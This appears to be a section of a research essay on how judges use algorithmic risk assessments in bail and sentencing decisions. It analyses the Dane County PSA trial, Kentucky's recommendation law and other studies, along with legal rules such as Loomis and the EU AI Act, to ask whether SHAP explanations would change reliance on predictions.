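American courts have given judges risk scores without SHAP charts for years, so their records show how much judges rely on unexplained predictions. A reassuring chart might help if judges often override good scores, but it would mostly add to overreliance if they already follow nearly every score. None of the studies below tested a SHAP explanation.

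In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment instruments have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest overreliance. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which use of the instruments was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). An effect of that size would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, which isn't obviously small. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised trial in Wisconsin deserves more weight.

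### The trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the points-based instrument described earlier, at first hearings after arrest. The judge chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The printout contained the scores, a recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, so the trial measures the combined effect of all this information.

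The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from counts published by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
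| Signature bond, when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |

The judge moved towards the recommendation, which meant choosing a signature bond in some cases and deciding against one in others. These changes cancelled out, so the number of signature bonds was the same in both groups.

The judge agreed with 69.9% of the recommendations without seeing them, so most of the agreement in cases where the judge saw the PSA would probably have happened anyway. Seeing the PSA reduced disagreement from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases. If seeing it never led the judge to reject a recommendation they would otherwise have followed, it changed the decision in about one in five of the cases where they would have disagreed with it. In the online experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people switched to the AI's answer in 35% of the cases where they initially disagreed with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that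 judges with the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in these data that figure is for cases without the PSA.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, describes the changes in decisions as statistically significant but modest. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the PSA, so their arguments may account for some of this effect.

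### Whether the PSA improved decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can reveal whether the PSA changed the number of mistakes, even though nobody knows how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The interim counts for new criminal activity show how this works:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 22.4% | 21.3% |
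| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The first row shows the mistaken releases. The third row includes the other mistakes, people who got cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because the PSA was provided at random, the total share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. If that share is 70%, unnecessary cash bail makes up 70 − 52.4 = 17.6% of cases without the PSA and 70 − 53.1 = 16.9% with it. The difference is 0.7 points whatever the true share is.

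The combined rate of both kinds of mistake fell by less than two points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found that always following the PSA would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's own decisions did. So the judge's frequent overrides in Dane County are not evidence that the judge relied on the PSA too little. A SHAP chart that persuaded the judge to agree with it more often would probably have made the decisions harsher without making them more accurate.

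Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative reasons why outcomes did not improve. People with high and low scores for missing court actually missed it at similar rates, so judges could learn little from the score about who would miss court. Bail itself may also have had little effect, because they estimate that the judge's decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants.

If the model were better, the same overrides could be a serious mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model decided whom to release before trial. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The real judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. With such a model, a SHAP chart that raised judges' confidence in the predictions might do some good.

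### Recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports a much larger effect in a study of about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points and described the case to a judge by phone. They could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the points. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The way officers calculated the risk did not change.

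Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, or about half, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. But judges still required money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. They could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

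The Kentucky and Dane County results differ less than they appear to. Kentucky judges had been requiring money bail in 69% of these cases, so there were far more disagreements that a recommendation could change. Fifteen points is about 22% of 69, close to the one in five in Dane County. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different methods and the Kentucky law also required judges to consider the risk level. Still, the "modest effects" in the review may partly reflect how often judges and instruments already agreed.

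Albright separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level by comparing defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law, and 12.7 points more likely after it. The labels "moderate" and "high" were used in both periods, so Albright attributes the extra 6.2 points mainly to the recommendation.

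The labels alone also seem to affect judges' decisions. After the law, defendants just inside the low-risk band avoided money bail 9.9 percentage points more often than those just inside the moderate band, although both groups got the same recommendation. A one-point difference on a 24-point scale can't justify much difference in confidence. A judge who saw the total score, with or without SHAP values, would at least know how close the case was to the cutoff.

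### Following a recommendation without believing it

Judges in Kentucky could already learn the risk level before 2011. Albright argues that the legislature's recommendation still changed their decisions because it reduced the blame they might face. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it.

In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when the expected cost of a mistaken release is higher than the expected cost of detention. Suppose the judge thinks a defendant has a 25% chance of causing trouble and counts the public blame as 8 units. The expected cost of release is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If money bail has an expected cost of 1.5, the judge requires it. Now a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 4 units. The expected cost of release falls to 1, and the judge releases the defendant, while still believing the risk is 25%. (The numbers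 are invented.)

Judges would then be relying on the prediction without being more confident in it. Some evidence for this comes from people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed an instrument to see that these people were low-risk, but the law still made release without money bail about 15 percentage points more common for them. Blame is not the only possible reason, since judges may also have read the law as a statement that the legislature wanted more people released, and changed their priorities accordingly.

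Some judges already use risk scores to protect themselves. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the judges who cited scores to support punitive decisions did so under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A SHAP chart could offer similar protection, because a judge who followed a prediction could cite its listed reasons if the decision went badly. If reliance rose after a court introduced SHAP, researchers would need to ask judges about confidence separately to know whether the charts had convinced any of them.

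### Which predictions judges override

Judges sentencing in Virginia have more reasons to depart from a score. The state uses a risk assessment to identify people convicted of drug and property offences who could safely be given an alternative to prison. In 2016, 46% of those assessed scored as low-risk and were eligible, according to *Judging Risk*. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the instrument, but detected no gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration rates.

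Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when judges overrode the instrument's recommendations, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences, while black defendants got longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges may have had aims other than reducing risk; mercy towards young offenders may be one. Such aims do not justify the racial pattern, and a SHAP chart for a model that doesn't use race would not reveal it. The instrument's influence also shrank over time, which suggests that judges were not growing dependent on it.

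Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges, and in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, some of them overrode the algorithm and made better release decisions than it recommended. To find out why, the researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm did not have. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of whether they would cause trouble.

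A SHAP chart would contain none of these facts. It might help the better judges confirm that the model had missed the aggravating circumstances. But the weaker judges could also conclude that it had missed the out-of-state address, and feel more confident in a bad override. Telling judges which missing facts predict misconduct would deal with this problem more directly than explaining the facts the model already has.

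*Ghosting the Machine*, based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing instrument, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". But according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the version judges received had been changed after public criticism and no longer showed them risk scores directly. Instead, it encouraged them to order a further report on low-risk and high-risk defendants, and none of the judges interviewed wanted to change how they ordered reports. Their indifference is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a visible prediction, with or without a chart.

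### How a trial can change the judge

The design of the Dane County trial may have affected how much the judge relied on the PSA. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the analysis treats each case as separate, although the same judge decided all of them. A judge who sees a score in only half the cases might ignore it to stay consistent, but use it if it came with every case.

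Suppose a judge's chance of following a recommendation they disagree with is 10%, plus 40% times the share of cases that come with a recommendation. If half the cases in a trial come with one, the chance is 10% + 20% = 30%. If every case does, it is 50%. If the instrument would recommend cash bail in 20 percentage points more cases than the judge would impose it alone, the trial would measure an increase in cash bail of 0.30 × 20 = 6 points, while full adoption would produce an increase of 0.50 × 20 = 10 points.

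The bias can also go the other way. A judge may have limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings and pay less attention as they accumulate. A trial that shows scores in half the cases would then overestimate the effect of showing them in every case. A judge may also lose trust in the instrument after seeing it make mistakes, so the result would depend on the tested model's accuracy.

Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no significant evidence that they did. Raji and Liu reply that this only tests the order of cases. Shuffling the order doesn't change the overall share of cases with a score, so the test can't detect a habit that a judge has formed because of that share. Their evidence is theory and simulations based on the Dane County data. In the simulations, changing how scores were distributed among imaginary judges altered the estimated effect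 by up to ten times for one group of defendants. This shows that the bias could be large but doesn't establish that it occurred.

Their remedy is to give different judges scores in different shares of their cases, for example in every case for some judges and in none for others. This design matters even more for SHAP, because what a judge learns from a chart may carry over to cases without one. But the trial needs many judges, and Dane County's interim data came from one judge.

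### Public defenders who hardly used a prediction

Lawyers may not use a prediction at all. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had said beforehand that they were strongly interested, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. They used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

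Interviews suggested several reasons. The defenders were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, even though it was more accurate than their intuition. Ethical questions about its design also reduced trust.

This is clearer evidence of underreliance than anything from the judges, because the predictions were better than the users' own. SHAP might have eased the distrust by showing which facts the software used, or deepened it by making the missing ones obvious, but it could not have affected users who never opened the program. The result also casts doubt on the enthusiasm that Parton and colleagues found among Italian judges for trying their rent prototype, because using that system would also be voluntary.

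### What the rules expect of judges

Legislators and courts have mostly worried about overreliance. *State v. Loomis* (2016) requires COMPAS scores to come with a written warning about the secrecy of the scoring method, the lack of validation for Wisconsin's population, and concerns that the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than they are. It also requires judges to give reasons other than the score that independently support the sentence.

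In the experiment described earlier, similar warnings did not help laypeople identify the defendants who reoffended. The duty to give independent reasons is more demanding, but a judge who uses a high score to support a sentence they already favoured can usually give other reasons. SHAP would address the secrecy but not the other two problems.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges interpret facts or apply the law, which would probably include the rent prototype. Providers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. SHAP could help people interpret the output, but in the experiments on fraud analysts and job counsellors it sometimes raised confidence without improving accuracy, which works against staying aware of automation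 bias. The Act does not name underreliance as a danger, although the public defenders' behaviour suggests it can be just as real.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A SHAP chart covers neither, because it can show why the model proposed a 40% rent cut but not whether that proposal led the judge to raise the cut from 20% to 30%, and the judge may not know either.

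Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Its requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as this one. Whether they bind a court now depends on whether that postponement became law.

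When courts use AI, Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. A judge could consult the rent prototype as a second opinion but could not leave the decision to it. Kentucky's judges were also formally free to decide for themselves, yet the recommendation still changed about one decision in seven.
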